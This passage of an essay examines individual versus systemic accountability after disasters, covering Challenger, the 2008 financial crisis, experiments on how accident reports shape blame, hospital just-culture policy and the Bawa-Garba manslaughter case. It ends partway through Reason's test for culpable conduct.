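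### What Vaughan wanted done about the people at the top

In her 1998 article, Vaughan writes that "people must be held responsible for action resulting in social harm" and that punishment is appropriate for this purpose, although Allinson's review gives the impression that she wanted nobody to answer for the disaster. She objects to relying on punishment alone, partly because she doubts that penalties deter people who do not see their conduct as wrong. She also argues that if an organization dismisses one manager but changes nothing else, the next manager will face the same pressures.

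She also attributes much of the disaster to decisions made above the level of the teleconference. She writes that powerful elites, meaning top NASA officials, Congress and the White House, "set up the tragedy". They made cheap, routine spaceflight a priority, contracted out work that NASA had once done itself, and promoted the programme by letting civilians fly. She says that they too intended no harm, but that leaves open whether they should have foreseen the effects of a tight budget and a fast schedule.

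Vaughan proposes that regulators hold top administrators accountable for their subordinates' actions, even when there is no "smoking gun", by requiring those administrators to match the organization's goals to its resources. A regulator could compare the planned number of flights with the staff, money and time available to prepare them, and order changes before anyone was hurt, without having to prove that an administrator knew about a particular O-ring. As the launch rate rose, one booster manager told Vaughan, "We were just getting buried under all this stuff," which an inspector could have discovered from the overtime records.

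She would have inspectors visit often and keep penalties in reserve, so her proposal includes the forum and the possible consequences that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. She is wary of fines because they take money from an organization that is already cutting corners. Her proposal seems easier to apply to a company than to NASA, because Congress largely controlled NASA's budget. But NASA's administrators could schedule fewer flights even if they could not get more money. How many staff are enough would still be a matter of judgment, and administrators would no doubt dispute it.

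### The financial crisis of 2008

Investigators of the Challenger launch could ask what each of the 34 people on one teleconference had known. The financial crisis had no comparable moment and many more causes. Willett (2016) notes that one writer listed more than thirty suggested factors, and that the official US inquiry could not produce a report that both Democrats and Republicans would sign. Alpaslan and Mitroff recount in *Swans, Swine, and Swindlers* that when Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive of Goldman Sachs, compared parts of the crisis to a "hurricane" at the inquiry's hearings, the chairman interrupted him. If the comparison were apt, bankers would have been no more to blame for those parts of the crisis than people are for a hurricane.

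Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, in which small failures spread through a complex and tightly coupled system before anyone can stop them, seems to support Blankfein. Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, argue that American mortgage finance was such a system. The initial failure was unusually high defaults. Low interest rates and a government policy of encouraging loans to less creditworthy households had helped create the conditions for these defaults. The losses then spread in ways that financial elites and officials were poorly equipped to control.

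Palmer and Maher find that wrongdoing played a role in both the design of the system and the way the crisis unfolded, so they do not exonerate the bankers. But they think powerful interests stand in the way of reform, and that it is difficult to label the people responsible as wrongdoers. This second difficulty may stem partly from their belief, according to UC Davis' *Organizational Crime*, that much wrongdoing comes from "mindless, mundane processes" such as rules and hierarchy. That belief is close to Vaughan's view of NASA, and it is hard to build a prosecution on it.

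Perrow (2010), in *The meltdown was not an accident*, rejects the use of his own theory to explain the financial crisis. He agrees that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, but says that the crisis was caused by the behaviour of key people who knew what risks they were imposing on their firms, their clients and society. In his view, complexity only made deception easier and the damage wider. He also criticizes scholars who trace the crisis to shared ideologies, saying that this makes the elites look like victims when they had crafted those ideologies to serve their own interests.

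The disagreement is partly about what counts as a normal accident. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, reserves the term for cases in which "everyone tries very hard to play safe" and the system fails regardless. Palmer and Maher rely mainly on the structural part of normal accident theory, which concerns how failures spread. Under Perrow's definition, bankers cannot use the theory as evidence that they were careful, because someone must show that people were careful before the theory applies.

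Perrow's evidence that the bankers knew of the danger consists largely of warnings from risk assessors inside the firms, government agencies, investors such as Warren Buffett and thousands of articles. He describes some of this evidence as anecdotal. A warning shows that an executive could have known of a danger, but not that the executive believed in it. Perrow has better evidence about Goldman Sachs, which bet against the loans it was selling to its own clients shortly before the collapse. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the crisis was like a hurricane nobody saw coming, though it concerns only one firm.

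Other bankers may have been sincere. *The financial crisis on trial* describes the economist Robert Shiller's view that a belief in ever-rising house prices spread through society like a contagion, and contrasts it with the view that blames greedy, reckless and often criminal behaviour. Each view could be true of different people. Palmer and Maher probably have the better explanation of why mortgage losses did so much damage elsewhere, while Perrow's is more useful for asking why firms took on the risk.

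### When an explanation excuses

Every decision has causes, including good ones. Their training also shaped the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch, and few people would say this reduces the credit they deserve. An explanation excuses someone only if it shows that they were blamelessly ignorant, as in Thompson's criteria, or that they really lacked control.

Some of the people involved in the launch have an excuse of this kind. Thomas, the launch director, knew the weather was cold, but nobody had told him about the launch constraint or the engineers' objections. He had little reason to suspect either, so his ignorance of the O-ring danger looks blameless. Boisjoly knew of the danger but had no vote, and he argued his case until it was clear that the managers were no longer listening. Structural secrecy helps explain Thomas's ignorance and hierarchy helps explain Boisjoly's lack of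 a vote, and these explanations excuse both men.

Thompson refuses to excuse deliberate or negligent ignorance, which philosophers call culpable ignorance. Judging it requires looking at the earlier point when the person failed to find out, or made it harder for others to tell them. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had plotted O-ring damage against temperature for every flight. Two staff investigators, neither an engineer, did so after the accident, and Vaughan writes that the chart proved the connection conclusively. The engineers could have drawn that chart, so they bear some responsibility for not knowing. But Boisjoly had been trying since October to get data on how the rubber behaved in the cold, and Vaughan reports that concern about cost and schedule kept the group from halting flights for more tests. Those who set the schedule therefore bear more of the responsibility for what the engineers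 did not know.

The same reasoning applies to top administrators who cut safety staff and testing. They can truthfully say that nobody told them how dangerous the joint had become, but they had cut the people and tests meant to find and report such dangers, and their own advisory panel had warned them about the shuttle. Structural secrecy explains why they did not know, but it excuses them less than it excuses Thomas because they had shaped the structure.

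To blame officials for their ignorance, an investigator must eventually trace it to a decision whose risks they knew or should have known at the time. NASA's officials did not yet know the risk when they chose Thiokol in 1973, before any test had shown the joint opening. When they later cut safety staff while planning more flights, they could much more easily have foreseen that they would hear about fewer problems.

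A junior trader at a bank who could not see the firm's total exposure may not have been to blame for missing the danger, but a chief executive who dismissed the firm's own risk assessors was, even if he sincerely believed that house prices would keep rising. If Perrow is right that financial elites promoted that kind of belief because they profited from it, their sincerity would be a weak excuse, since they would have talked themselves into it.

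## What readers of systemic accident reports recommend

Pellegrino's complaint about "systems problems" was partly a prediction about how people react to explanations. Researchers can test it by giving people different accounts of the same accident and asking what should happen next. The results are fairly clear for front-line staff, but researchers have much less evidence about executives.

### Three reports of a falling tool

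Heraghty, Dekker and Rae ran the most direct test in *Accident Report Interpretation* (2018), using a real construction site accident. Two fitters were bolting a door shut near the top of a tall vessel when one of them knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool off a bolt. It fell 16 metres through a gap in the scaffolding and landed near some insulation workers, who were not hurt. The researchers recruited 93 employees of three construction companies, including engineers, construction managers and safety advisers. Each read one of three reports, assigned at random, and proposed three preventive or corrective actions.

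One group read the original company report, a linear story about what the fitters did and failed to do, with identifying details removed. The fitters had listed rubber drop mats and tool lanyards (straps that tether a tool) as required in their risk assessment but used neither, even though the lanyards were in a bag beside them. The second group read a systemic report, which had a one-paragraph summary and a chart of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats for five parts of the job, such as the morning briefing and the equipment. The third group read accounts by five of the people involved, in their own words.

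Those accounts contained many details that the linear report left out or reduced to a phrase about "commercial reasons". One fitter was working his nineteenth twelve-hour shift in as many days. The scaffold was supposed to have mesh and nets to catch falling objects, but the scaffolders had orders to move to the next vessel before installing them, because the project stood to lose £20 million if it missed a deadline. The fitters needed the heavy tool only because the company's commercial team had frozen purchases of new equipment, including a more suitable wrench.

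About 28% of the responses to the linear report focused on the people involved, compared with 8% for the systemic report and 5% for the multiple accounts. Only readers of the linear report proposed punishment. Their four proposals included "immediate dismissal of mechanical crew" and disciplinary action against supervisors.

| Response | Linear report | Systemic report | Multiple accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
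| Punish the people involved | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Train or correct the people involved | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Comment on what people should have done | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Comment on what should have been different in the system | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Change the physical workplace | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Change how workers guard against dropped tools | 25 | 26 | 15 |
| Change other practices, such as briefings and coordination | 32 | 28 | 50 |

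More than half of the person-focused responses to the linear report were comments such as "Workers should have used the tool lanyards", which propose no new action. Readers made about as many comments of this kind after every report (16, 18 and 16), but after the linear report nearly all of them were about people. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998) offers a likely reason. It argues, from three studies, that people think about an accident by imagining one earlier event going differently. They tend to pick a human action, and then propose remedies that change only people's behaviour. A reader who knows about the missing nets and the purchasing freeze can imagine changing those instead.

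The finding about punishment depends on four responses, all to the linear report. If chance alone had distributed them among three equal groups, that would happen about once in 81 tries, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It becomes more plausible if one reader wrote two of the responses. The researchers counted responses instead of readers, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is. Their systemic report was a chart borrowed from business planning, not an analysis by Leveson's or Rasmussen's methods. Heraghty, who worked for one of the companies, wrote both alternative reports, although two coders classified the responses blind and agreed closely.

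A bigger problem is that the reports differed in content as well as style, so Heraghty and colleagues' experiment cannot show whether readers went easier on the fitters because of the style of explanation or because they had learned new facts. They argue that a report's style determines its content, because an investigator looking for broken rules will tend to leave out background such as the purchasing freeze. They are probably right about how investigators work, but that does not separate the two possible effects on readers.

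Wording can shift blame even when the facts stay the same. In *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, Fausey and Boroditsky (2010) described a fire that started as a Mrs Smith reached for a napkin. One version said she "toppled the candle" and the other said "the candle toppled". Readers of the first version blamed her more and held her liable for more of the damage, according to *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025). Wording therefore probably accounts for some of the difference between the construction reports, but it is impossible to say how much.

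The falling tool hurt nobody and the readers all worked in construction, which may have kept demands for punishment low. In *Investigators are human too*, a study of how people judge hospital incidents, participants rated staff as more responsible when the patient died (3.25 on average) than when the patient suffered little or no harm (2.99). Ratings differed more between audiences, averaging 3.67 among members of the public and 2.82 among clinical experts. A systemic report that satisfies safety professionals may therefore be less persuasive to bereaved families or newspaper readers.

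### A pedestrian's death in three versions

*News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* (Hannigan, 2021) describes an experiment by Kelcie Ralph, Tara Goddard and two colleagues that came closer to isolating the effect of context. According to Gizmodo Australia, 999 people each read one of three versions of a news story about a pedestrian's death. The first described an "accident" involving a pedestrian in dark clothing. The second described a "crash" in which a driver struck the pedestrian. The third was similar to the second but added a paragraph about the rising number of pedestrian deaths on a fast road with few streetlights.

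Readers of the first version were far more likely to blame the pedestrian, while those who read the second put more blame on the driver. This shift in blame left support for changes to infrastructure almost the same, at 85.3% and 85.2%, but adding the extra paragraph about the road raised it to 93.4%. The increase was only eight percentage points, but support was already too high to rise much further.

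Readers of the third version were also far more likely to blame "other" factors, which the researchers did not specify, according to Gizmodo Australia. Some readers may have meant the officials who left the road badly lit, and others the darkness itself. A forum can question only the officials, so a rise in blame for "other" factors could mean either more accountability or less.

### What people thought of the companies

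Some readers of the construction reports recommended changes beyond the site. One who had read the multiple accounts wanted managers to reconsider "commercial embargos" that affect safety. Another wanted to show management how its commercial decisions affected operations further down. The coders had no category for leadership decisions, so they filed these responses under general changes to the system.

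No reader of either alternative report recommended punishing anyone, including whoever had frozen the purchases. But the readers had little opportunity to hold an executive accountable, because on the form they were asked only for preventive and corrective actions, and the supervisor had attributed the freeze to a "corporate commercial team" without naming a person. The result is therefore weak evidence for critics who might say that systemic analysis lets leaders escape accountability.

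Other researchers have asked about organizations directly, often in cases involving software. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues told people about a company that hired almost no women because its first round of screening rated them lower. Some participants read that a human specialist did the screening, and others that an algorithm did. The comparison is relevant because an algorithm, like a badly designed system, can do harm without an obvious individual culprit. On a 100-point scale, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73 when a human did the screening and 61 when an algorithm did.

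Judgments of the company were mixed. In one study, outrage at the company averaged 65 after discrimination by an algorithm and 60 after discrimination by a human, a difference that was not significant. Participants already disliked the use of an algorithm before they heard about any discrimination, so hearing about it raised their outrage less. In another study, which combined blame, anger and support for punishment, the company that used an algorithm was judged slightly less harshly, scoring 54 against 60 for the company that used a human. Bigman and colleagues also found that people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a human.

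They also surveyed 155 workers at Norwegian technology companies, who were slightly less outraged by an algorithm's discrimination than by a human's. The researchers asked how far the company should apologize publicly, conduct an internal audit and try to hire more women, and the answers did not differ significantly between the two cases. People may therefore expect an organization to do just as much to make amends even when they are less angry, although a survey this size could easily miss a modest difference.

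Outrage at an algorithm's discrimination also depended on what people knew about its makers. Without such information, outrage averaged 5.52 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.85 when a human discriminated. When participants learned that the makers ran a company hostile to women, the average was 5.83. Participants rated the algorithm's behaviour, not its makers, so this is only indirect evidence about leaders. But it suggests that a systemic report may reduce outrage if it describes only the faulty system, and reduce it less if it also describes the conduct of the people who built it.

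Petersen and Almor tested whether people hold a company less responsible for harm when its AI is described as an actor rather than a tool. Their 122 students read about "Dr. A.I.", a program whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. On average, they rated the company's responsibility at 72 out of 100 when the AI was described as an actor and 69 when it was described as a tool. The actor wording lowered the rating only in a statistical model that adjusted for the students' experience with AI. This is weak evidence that companies can escape blame by describing their products as agents.

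Experiments on partly automated cars differ on whom people blame for crashes. According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, Peng Liu and colleagues found that people blamed the automation and its manufacturer more when the automation caused a crash than when a human driver did. But participants in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* mainly blamed the driver, even though they recognized that the automation had made the crash harder to avoid. People can evidently understand how a system contributed to an accident and still blame the person closest to it.

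A company does not necessarily benefit when attention falls on an individual's mistake. Communication Currents, a magazine about communication research, reports that people see the airline industry as more responsible for an accident when stories attribute it to human error than when they attribute it to weather. If the same holds for other industries, companies benefit most from explanations that cite forces nobody controls, such as Lloyd Blankfein's "hurricane". An investigator who writes that "production pressure" caused an accident may likewise make the company seem less responsible. Writing that managers sent the scaffolders away before they had fitted the nets would instead give readers a decision to judge.

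Journalists may not choose between these kinds of explanation impartially. *Framing 'bad news'*, a study of how the news media cover tragedies, found that coverage tended to blame outsiders and treat local elites as innocent. This supports the claim that powerful people benefit from impersonal explanations, but the bias lies in who receives them, and a fair investigator could apply them to everyone.

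### An experiment on executives

The evidence suggests that systemic reports reduce blame for front-line staff and lead readers to recommend changes to how work is done. It does not establish whether they reduce or increase blame for executives. To find out, researchers would need to separate the effect of learning about a leadership decision from the effect of reading a systemic explanation of it.

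They could do this with four versions of the report on the falling tool. The first would be a linear report that omits the purchasing freeze and the order to the scaffolders. The second would add both facts to that report. The third would present the same facts in a systemic analysis, and the fourth would also name the person who made each decision. Readers would judge the fitters, the supervisor and the senior managers separately.

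Suppose average blame for the senior managers, on a 100-point scale, was 20 for the first version, 50 for the second and 40 for the third. Critics would be right that systemic explanation had excused the managers somewhat, because blame fell by 10 points when the facts stayed the same. But blame would still be 20 points higher than in the first version, so defenders would be right that the managers faced more judgment than under an ordinary linear report. If the fourth version scored above 40, investigators could recover some of the lost blame by naming the decision-makers.

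The researchers could ask readers to rate culpability, preventability and the need for punishment, as Nees, Sharma and Shore (2020) did in a study of news stories attributing accidents to "human error". They should also ask who ought to explain each decision, to whom, and who must put things right, since a reader might want a director to answer for a purchasing freeze without wanting the director punished. Bigman and colleagues calculated that they needed about 800 people to have a good chance of detecting a small difference between two groups, so four versions would need about 1,600. Some of those readers should be company directors and regulators, because they often decide what happens to an executive after a report and may not judge as the public does.

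## No-blame policy and individual accountability in hospitals

The experiments on accident reports dealt with one accident at a time, but hospitals need a standing policy because their staff make mistakes every day. In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, published *To Err Is Human*, a report on medical errors. According to *Is it time to put "no blame" in the corner?* (Today's Hospitalist, 2009), the report began a period in which hospitals tried to stop blaming individuals and redesign their systems instead.

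In *Personal accountability in healthcare* (2012), the American physician Robert Wachter gave two reasons why reformers had adopted the no-blame approach. The first was that most errors come from good people trying their best. The second was political, because American doctors associated "medical errors" with malpractice suits and reformers saw no other hope of getting them to take part. Peter Pronovost, a patient safety expert at Johns Hopkins, credits the approach with encouraging staff to disclose errors, according to Claims Journal's *Preventing Medical Errors* (2009).

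These reasons protect different people. The argument that staff don't deserve punishment because they meant no harm doesn't protect a surgeon who knowingly skips a safety check. The argument about disclosure does, because anyone who expects punishment has a reason to keep quiet. But it applies only to errors that a hospital learns about from its staff, such as a wrong dose when the nurse who gave it may be the only person who knows. It doesn't apply to a doctor who fails to clean her hands, because anyone in the corridor can see that.

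### Rules that staff choose to ignore

*Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) uses hand hygiene as its main example. Infections acquired during treatment, mostly in hospitals, kill an estimated 100,000 people a year in the United States, yet Wachter wrote on The Health Care Blog (2009) that hand hygiene rates at most hospitals were between 30% and 70%. When he asked hospitals what they were doing about it, they always said they were trying to fix the system. He found this hard to accept in buildings with a gel dispenser every two feet. His own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge paperwork, but he could go five years without cleaning his hands and face no consequences.

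Wachter and Pronovost did not want hospitals to punish occasional slips. Wachter lists six conditions that a hospital should meet before it holds individuals accountable for ignoring a safety practice:

- The safety problem is important.
- Strong evidence shows that the practice reduces harm.
- Clinicians have learned about the practice and the evidence for it.
- The hospital has made the practice easy to follow and dealt with any unexpected effects.
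- Clinicians know which behaviour they will have to answer for.
- The hospital has a fair and open way of checking compliance.

Even then, warnings and counselling should come before any penalty. Claims Journal reports that a clinician who persistently failed to wash their hands would have to retrain and would be barred from treating patients for a week without pay. A surgeon who repeatedly skipped the "time out", a final check before an operation, would have to retrain and would lose access to the operating room for two weeks without pay. Clinicians who kept failing to use and sign the checklist for inserting catheters would face similar penalties.

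The hospital's managers are responsible for meeting most of these conditions, so the proposal does not let them discipline staff instead of fixing the system. If they have not bought the dispensers or trained the staff, they cannot fairly suspend anyone for not cleaning their hands. A systemic analysis has to come first, because it shows whether someone still chose not to comply after the obstacles were removed.

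It is less clear that the penalties would work. Wachter told Today's Hospitalist that he knew of no hospital using them to enforce safety practices. When people warned him that he would have to fire half the medical staff, he guessed that suspending one physician would be enough. A physician commenting on his blog post described a hospital whose chief executive personally confronted staff who had not washed their hands, and said that compliance rose from 7% to between 85% and 90%. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that attention from hospital leaders may achieve much of what Wachter and Pronovost expected from suspensions.

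*Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (Neerukonda, 2011) notes that Wachter and Pronovost also wanted doctors, nurses and technicians to face the same penalties. Hospitals had been treating them differently. Most American physicians were self-employed and could take their patients, and the revenue, to another hospital. Wachter says that hospitals were therefore reluctant to discipline them, even where they had disciplined nurses for reckless behaviour. In such a hospital, "no blame" is partly a result of physicians' ability to leave.

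### The case for holding managers to account

Wachter describes a 36-year-old man who hit his head playing basketball. The emergency doctor at his rural hospital, which had no brain scanner, feared bleeding and asked a neurologist at the regional hospital to accept him. The neurologist refused twice. Another physician there eventually accepted the patient, whose condition worsened overnight. The neurologist, reached at home, said he would see him in the morning, but the man died of a stroke before then.

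Wachter regards the neurologist's refusal to come in as a personal failing, although he accepts that a better system might have helped. The emergency doctor "had no recourse" when a specialist turned her down. Someone at the regional hospital could have set up a way for her to appeal. Criticizing managers for not doing so would not excuse the neurologist, who could have driven to the hospital.

By 2012 Wachter thought that choosing whether to hold individuals or institutions accountable had become a problem in itself. Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, was about to start penalizing hospitals, but not individual clinicians, for poor safety. Hospitals were responding by passing the pressure down to their units and sometimes to individual staff. He warned that accountability can easily be pushed too far down the hierarchy. In contrast, he cited Jeannette Ives-Erickson,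 a nursing leader who would ask a nurse after a bad error, "Did you do this on purpose?" If the nurse said no, Ives-Erickson would say the error was her own fault, because she was responsible for creating safe systems.

Her answer was generous to the nurse, and it probably encouraged others to report errors. But it isn't accountability as Bovens defines it, because no forum in the story could question Ives-Erickson about the system or impose consequences on her. A leader who tells a subordinate "it is my fault" accepts responsibility without having to explain anything. To hold Ives-Erickson accountable in the way Wachter wants managers to be, a board or regulator would have to ask what she had changed since the last error.

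### "Ought implies can" on an under-resourced ward

Aveling and colleagues carried out 664 hours of observation and interviewed 126 people in three English and two African hospitals. Their condition that a person must have had enough freedom and resources rests on the principle that "ought implies can": people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. A doctor standing next to a gel dispenser can clearly clean her hands, but on many wards it is much harder to tell what staff could have done.

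The African hospitals often had too few machines to help newborn babies breathe. A nurse is not accountable for failing to connect a baby to a machine the hospital does not own. One nurse said that her unit received more children than it had room for, and that only the director could limit admissions. But senior managers at the African hospitals said that regional or national authorities would not let them limit admissions or appoint more staff. English managers made similar complaints about external targets and restrictions.

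If the managers were right, the principle excuses them as well as the nurse, and the question passes to the officials who set the limits. Those officials may reply that the country is poor. The excuse may be true of everyone, in which case nobody is to blame for the shortage. But a forum has to check it at each level, because people can easily believe they have no choice when they do.

Aveling and colleagues observed a case in which a very sick baby received fluids and antibiotics several hours late. A junior doctor first blamed the parents for not bringing the drugs, then claimed the hospital had run out. A senior doctor found them nearby within minutes. The junior doctor had worked on a ward where people assumed that "nothing is ever available here". That assumption had discouraged him from looking, and by not looking he helped to sustain it for the next trainee.

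Aveling and colleagues say that individuals both shape the system and are shaped by it. Some staff at the African hospitals improved it by building their own breathing devices, and English nurses did so by covering each other's hourly checks when they were short-staffed. At a meeting about twins who had died of sepsis, a senior doctor refused to blame the system because the doctor on duty had not come in that Sunday. "The system may have problems, but you must do your part," he said. A shortage of machines would not have excused the absent doctor, because coming to work did not depend on having them.

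Managers are also individuals with choices, and Aveling and colleagues warn against treating them as part of "the system". Even without more money, managers can set clear expectations and follow up when these are not met. One African hospital stopped using a surgical safety checklist because no forum monitored its use and nurses could not challenge senior doctors. Fixing either problem would have taken some authority and persistence, but probably not much money. Five hospitals are too few to show how common such cases are, but these cases show that a small budget does not prove a manager could have done nothing.

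### The prosecution of Hadiza Bawa-Garba

Jack Adcock, a six-year-old with Down's syndrome and a heart condition, was limp and unresponsive when he arrived at the children's assessment unit of Leicester Royal Infirmary at about 10.15 am on 18 February 2011. Pneumonia had caused septic shock, and he died at 9.20 that evening. Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician, was the most senior junior doctor on duty. The BBC reported that she had expected to work on the general ward, but the assessment unit needed someone to cover it.

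*Bawa-Garba -v- GMC* (Burnett, Etherton and Rafferty, 2018) sets out both the prosecution's criticisms of Bawa-Garba and her defence. The right-hand column of the table is based partly on her defence.

| Part of Jack's care | What Bawa-Garba did or failed to do | What others did, or the hospital lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, taken at 12.01 pm | Did not look at it until about 3 pm, which she agreed was too late | Nurses did not tell her it was ready while she treated other children |
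| Antibiotics | Prescribed them at about 3 pm | Nurses took another hour to give them |
| Blood tests, ordered at about 10.45 am | Did not act properly on signs of infection and organ failure when the results came | A computer failure delayed the results until about 4.15 pm |
| Monitoring | Did not reassess Jack after her first diagnosis | A nurse switched off the oxygen monitor without telling her and did not report his high temperature |
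| Senior help | Told a consultant at 4.30 pm that Jack was much better, and raised no concerns at 6.30 pm | The hospital had no system for automatic review by a consultant |

She had recently returned from 14 months of maternity leave, and this was her first shift in an acute setting since returning. She was covering the emergency department and a ward as well as the unit, and she worked 12 or 13 hours without a break.

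Some of these conditions, such as the delayed results and the number of other patients, help explain why she made mistakes. Others, such as the lack of an automatic consultant review, explain only why nobody caught them. A review might have saved Jack, but its absence did not make his blood tests harder for her to interpret. Evidence about workload can therefore reduce her culpability, while evidence about missing safeguards mainly shows who else should have acted.

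Prosecutors told Bawa-Garba in 2012 that they would not charge her, then changed their minds after an inquest. In November 2015 a jury convicted her and Isabel Amaro, an agency nurse, of gross negligence manslaughter, which means causing a death through negligence so bad that it amounts to a crime. The jury acquitted the ward sister. The judge had told jurors they could convict only if the conduct was "truly exceptionally bad". He gave Bawa-Garba a suspended two-year prison sentence and said there might be some merit in the comment that she shared responsibility with others.

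In June 2017 a medical tribunal suspended Dr Bawa-Garba from practice for 12 months. It considered the hospital's failings, found no evidence that she had acted deliberately or recklessly, and noted that she had since practised safely for almost four years. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, wanted her removed from the medical register. It appealed because it thought the tribunal had re-examined the criminal case and reached a milder conclusion than the jury, according to Hempsons' *A summary of the Dr Bawa-Garba case*.

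The High Court agreed with the GMC in January 2018 and ordered her removal from the medical register. Mr Justice Ouseley accepted that the hospital's failings might reduce her culpability, but not below the level the jury had found. He added that the lack of safety nets did not make her own failings less serious. He was right, but the tribunal still had to decide what sanction to impose on a doctor who had since improved.

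In August 2018 the Court of Appeal restored the suspension. The court's summary of its ruling, *Bawa-Garba (Appellant) v General Medical Council (Respondent)* (2018), explains that the jury had judged Bawa-Garba's past conduct, whereas the tribunal's task was to protect the public in future. Even "truly exceptionally bad" conduct comes in degrees, and the trial judge had taken the hospital's failings into account when he chose a light sentence. The tribunal could also take those failings into account when it chose its penalty.

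The systemic evidence therefore led to a milder penalty for Bawa-Garba, but her conviction and suspension stood. This is some evidence that systemic explanations do not abolish individual accountability. They did not make anyone more senior accountable either. The Court of Appeal summary mentions a computer failure and the lack of a consultant on the unit throughout the day, but it does not identify anyone responsible for preventing them. Doing so was outside the court's task, which was to decide whether one doctor's penalty was lawful.

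The World Socialist Web Site (2018), a campaigning outlet that sided with Bawa-Garba, reports that prosecutors found too little evidence to charge the hospital, which was instead told to change how it managed sick children. Griffiths (2026), in *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughter*, shows that investigators often look at organizations. Among 290 suspects in medical manslaughter cases between 2007 and early 2018, she counted 54 organizations, including 40 hospitals. But prosecutors face serious evidential problems when they try to charge a hospital trust.

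The case also shows how much the outcome can depend on who can afford a defence. Doctors raised more than £200,000 for Bawa-Garba's appeal against removal from the register. Amaro had no lawyer at her tribunal, which struck her off, although Griffiths thinks she had similar mitigating circumstances. Nobody can know whether a lawyer would have saved her career, but no comparable campaign put the hospital's failings before her tribunal.

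### What the Williams Review advised

The government asked Professor Sir Norman Williams to review how the authorities handled manslaughter cases in healthcare, partly because doctors feared prosecution for simple errors in badly run hospitals. His report, the Department of Health and Social Care's *Gross negligence manslaughter in healthcare* (2018), recommended clearer guidance so that investigators would pursue only exceptionally bad conduct, but did not propose changing the offence. It also recommended that investigators consider the hospital's conditions alongside the individual's actions, and that bereaved families receive honest explanations and a chance to take part in investigations.

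The review also recommended that the GMC lose its power to demand the reflective notes that doctors write to learn from their mistakes. This applies the reporting argument quite narrowly, because investigators could still use medical records and witnesses. Doctors would have less reason to censor what they write for their own training.

Its best-known recommendation was to remove the GMC's right to appeal against tribunal decisions, which the GMC had used against Bawa-Garba. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, would keep its own right of appeal. The government accepted this recommendation in 2018, but in June 2026 Pye (2026) reported in *GMC retaining right to appeal tribunal decisions ‘threatens’ doctors’ confidence* that ministers now planned to keep the GMC's right and extend it to interim measures. The General Medical Council (2026) says these proposals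 arose from Lord Mann's review of antisemitism and racism in the NHS.

The BMA, the doctors' trade union, took legal action over how the government had consulted on the plan, and the government agreed to consult again. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) opened on 3 December and closes on 11 February 2027. More than eight years after the review, doctors still do not know whether the GMC will keep this power.

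### Fear of punishment and the actual risk

Prosecutions are much rarer than doctors fear. The Williams Review counted 47 health professionals prosecuted for gross negligence manslaughter between 1994 and 2018. Courts convicted 23 of them and later overturned four convictions. Griffiths found that 12 of 192 investigations (6%) between 2007 and early 2018 led to a prosecution, and that prosecutors have brought three more cases since.

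Griffiths found that in about half of the cases she could analyse, someone had made a momentary mistake without realizing it. Prosecutors pursued none of these cases. In one, a nurse forgot about a patient's allergy and gave the patient penicillin, on a ward so understaffed and overcrowded that the nurse was "intellectually and emotionally overloaded". The other half involved some awareness of risk, such as when staff ignored safety rules on mental health wards. These proportions are approximate because Griffiths had little information about 47 of the 192 cases and relied partly on news reports.

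Her findings should reassure a doctor who worries about a single slip. They are less reassuring about a day like Bawa-Garba's, when the failings continued for hours but the tribunal found nothing deliberate or reckless about them. A tired doctor who misreads a patient's condition early may well keep misreading it, and the mistake no longer counts as momentary.

Fear can affect safety even when the risk is smaller than staff believe. The Williams panel concluded that frightened staff become cautious about being open, which makes it harder to learn from deaths. Trainees in the African hospitals that Aveling and colleagues studied sometimes recorded something other than what had happened because they feared humiliation or corrupt legal proceedings. Some British staff said they didn't raise safety concerns because they feared bullying or damage to their careers.

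In a 2010 survey of American physicians that Wachter cites, more than two-thirds said they had a duty to report an impaired or incompetent colleague, but a third of those who could name such a colleague had not reported them. Wachter attributes this to doctors learning to be collegial and avoid confrontation, so fear of punishment is not the only reason problems stay hidden. A promise not to punish honest errors would do little to persuade a doctor who is reluctant to expose a friend.

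Neither these interviews nor the survey shows whether staff fear punishment less in hospitals with a just culture policy. Researchers could test this by asking staff the same questions before and after a hospital adopts one, and comparing the change with the change in similar hospitals without one. They would also need to check what the hospital did after real errors. Wachter says that many hospitals, including some that had paid consultants for just culture training, still avoided disciplining people, especially physicians. Staff in all five of Aveling and colleagues' hospitals suspected that much of the real power lay outside the formal procedures.

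A hospital's policy may also do little to reduce staff's fear of punishment by outside bodies. Leicester Royal Infirmary kept Bawa-Garba in her job until her conviction, and a senior colleague met her regularly to supervise her progress. Prosecutors and the GMC sought harsher consequences, and a hospital cannot promise fair treatment on their behalf.

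## Tests for culpable conduct, applied to executives

A just culture policy needs a way to separate honest error from culpable conduct. James Reason, who devised the Swiss cheese model, and David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, produced two of the best-known tests. Both designed their tests mainly for front-line staff, and either test can understate the culpability of an executive who makes a dangerous decision.

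### Reason's decision tree

A no-blame culture is "neither feasible nor desirable", according to Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. He thought that staff would see an amnesty for sabotage or drunkenness as unjust. But he also estimated that perhaps 90% of unsafe acts, or more, are blameless. To find the others, an investigator takes each unsafe act separately and works through a series of questions:

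1. Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? If so, it is probably sabotage or another crime.
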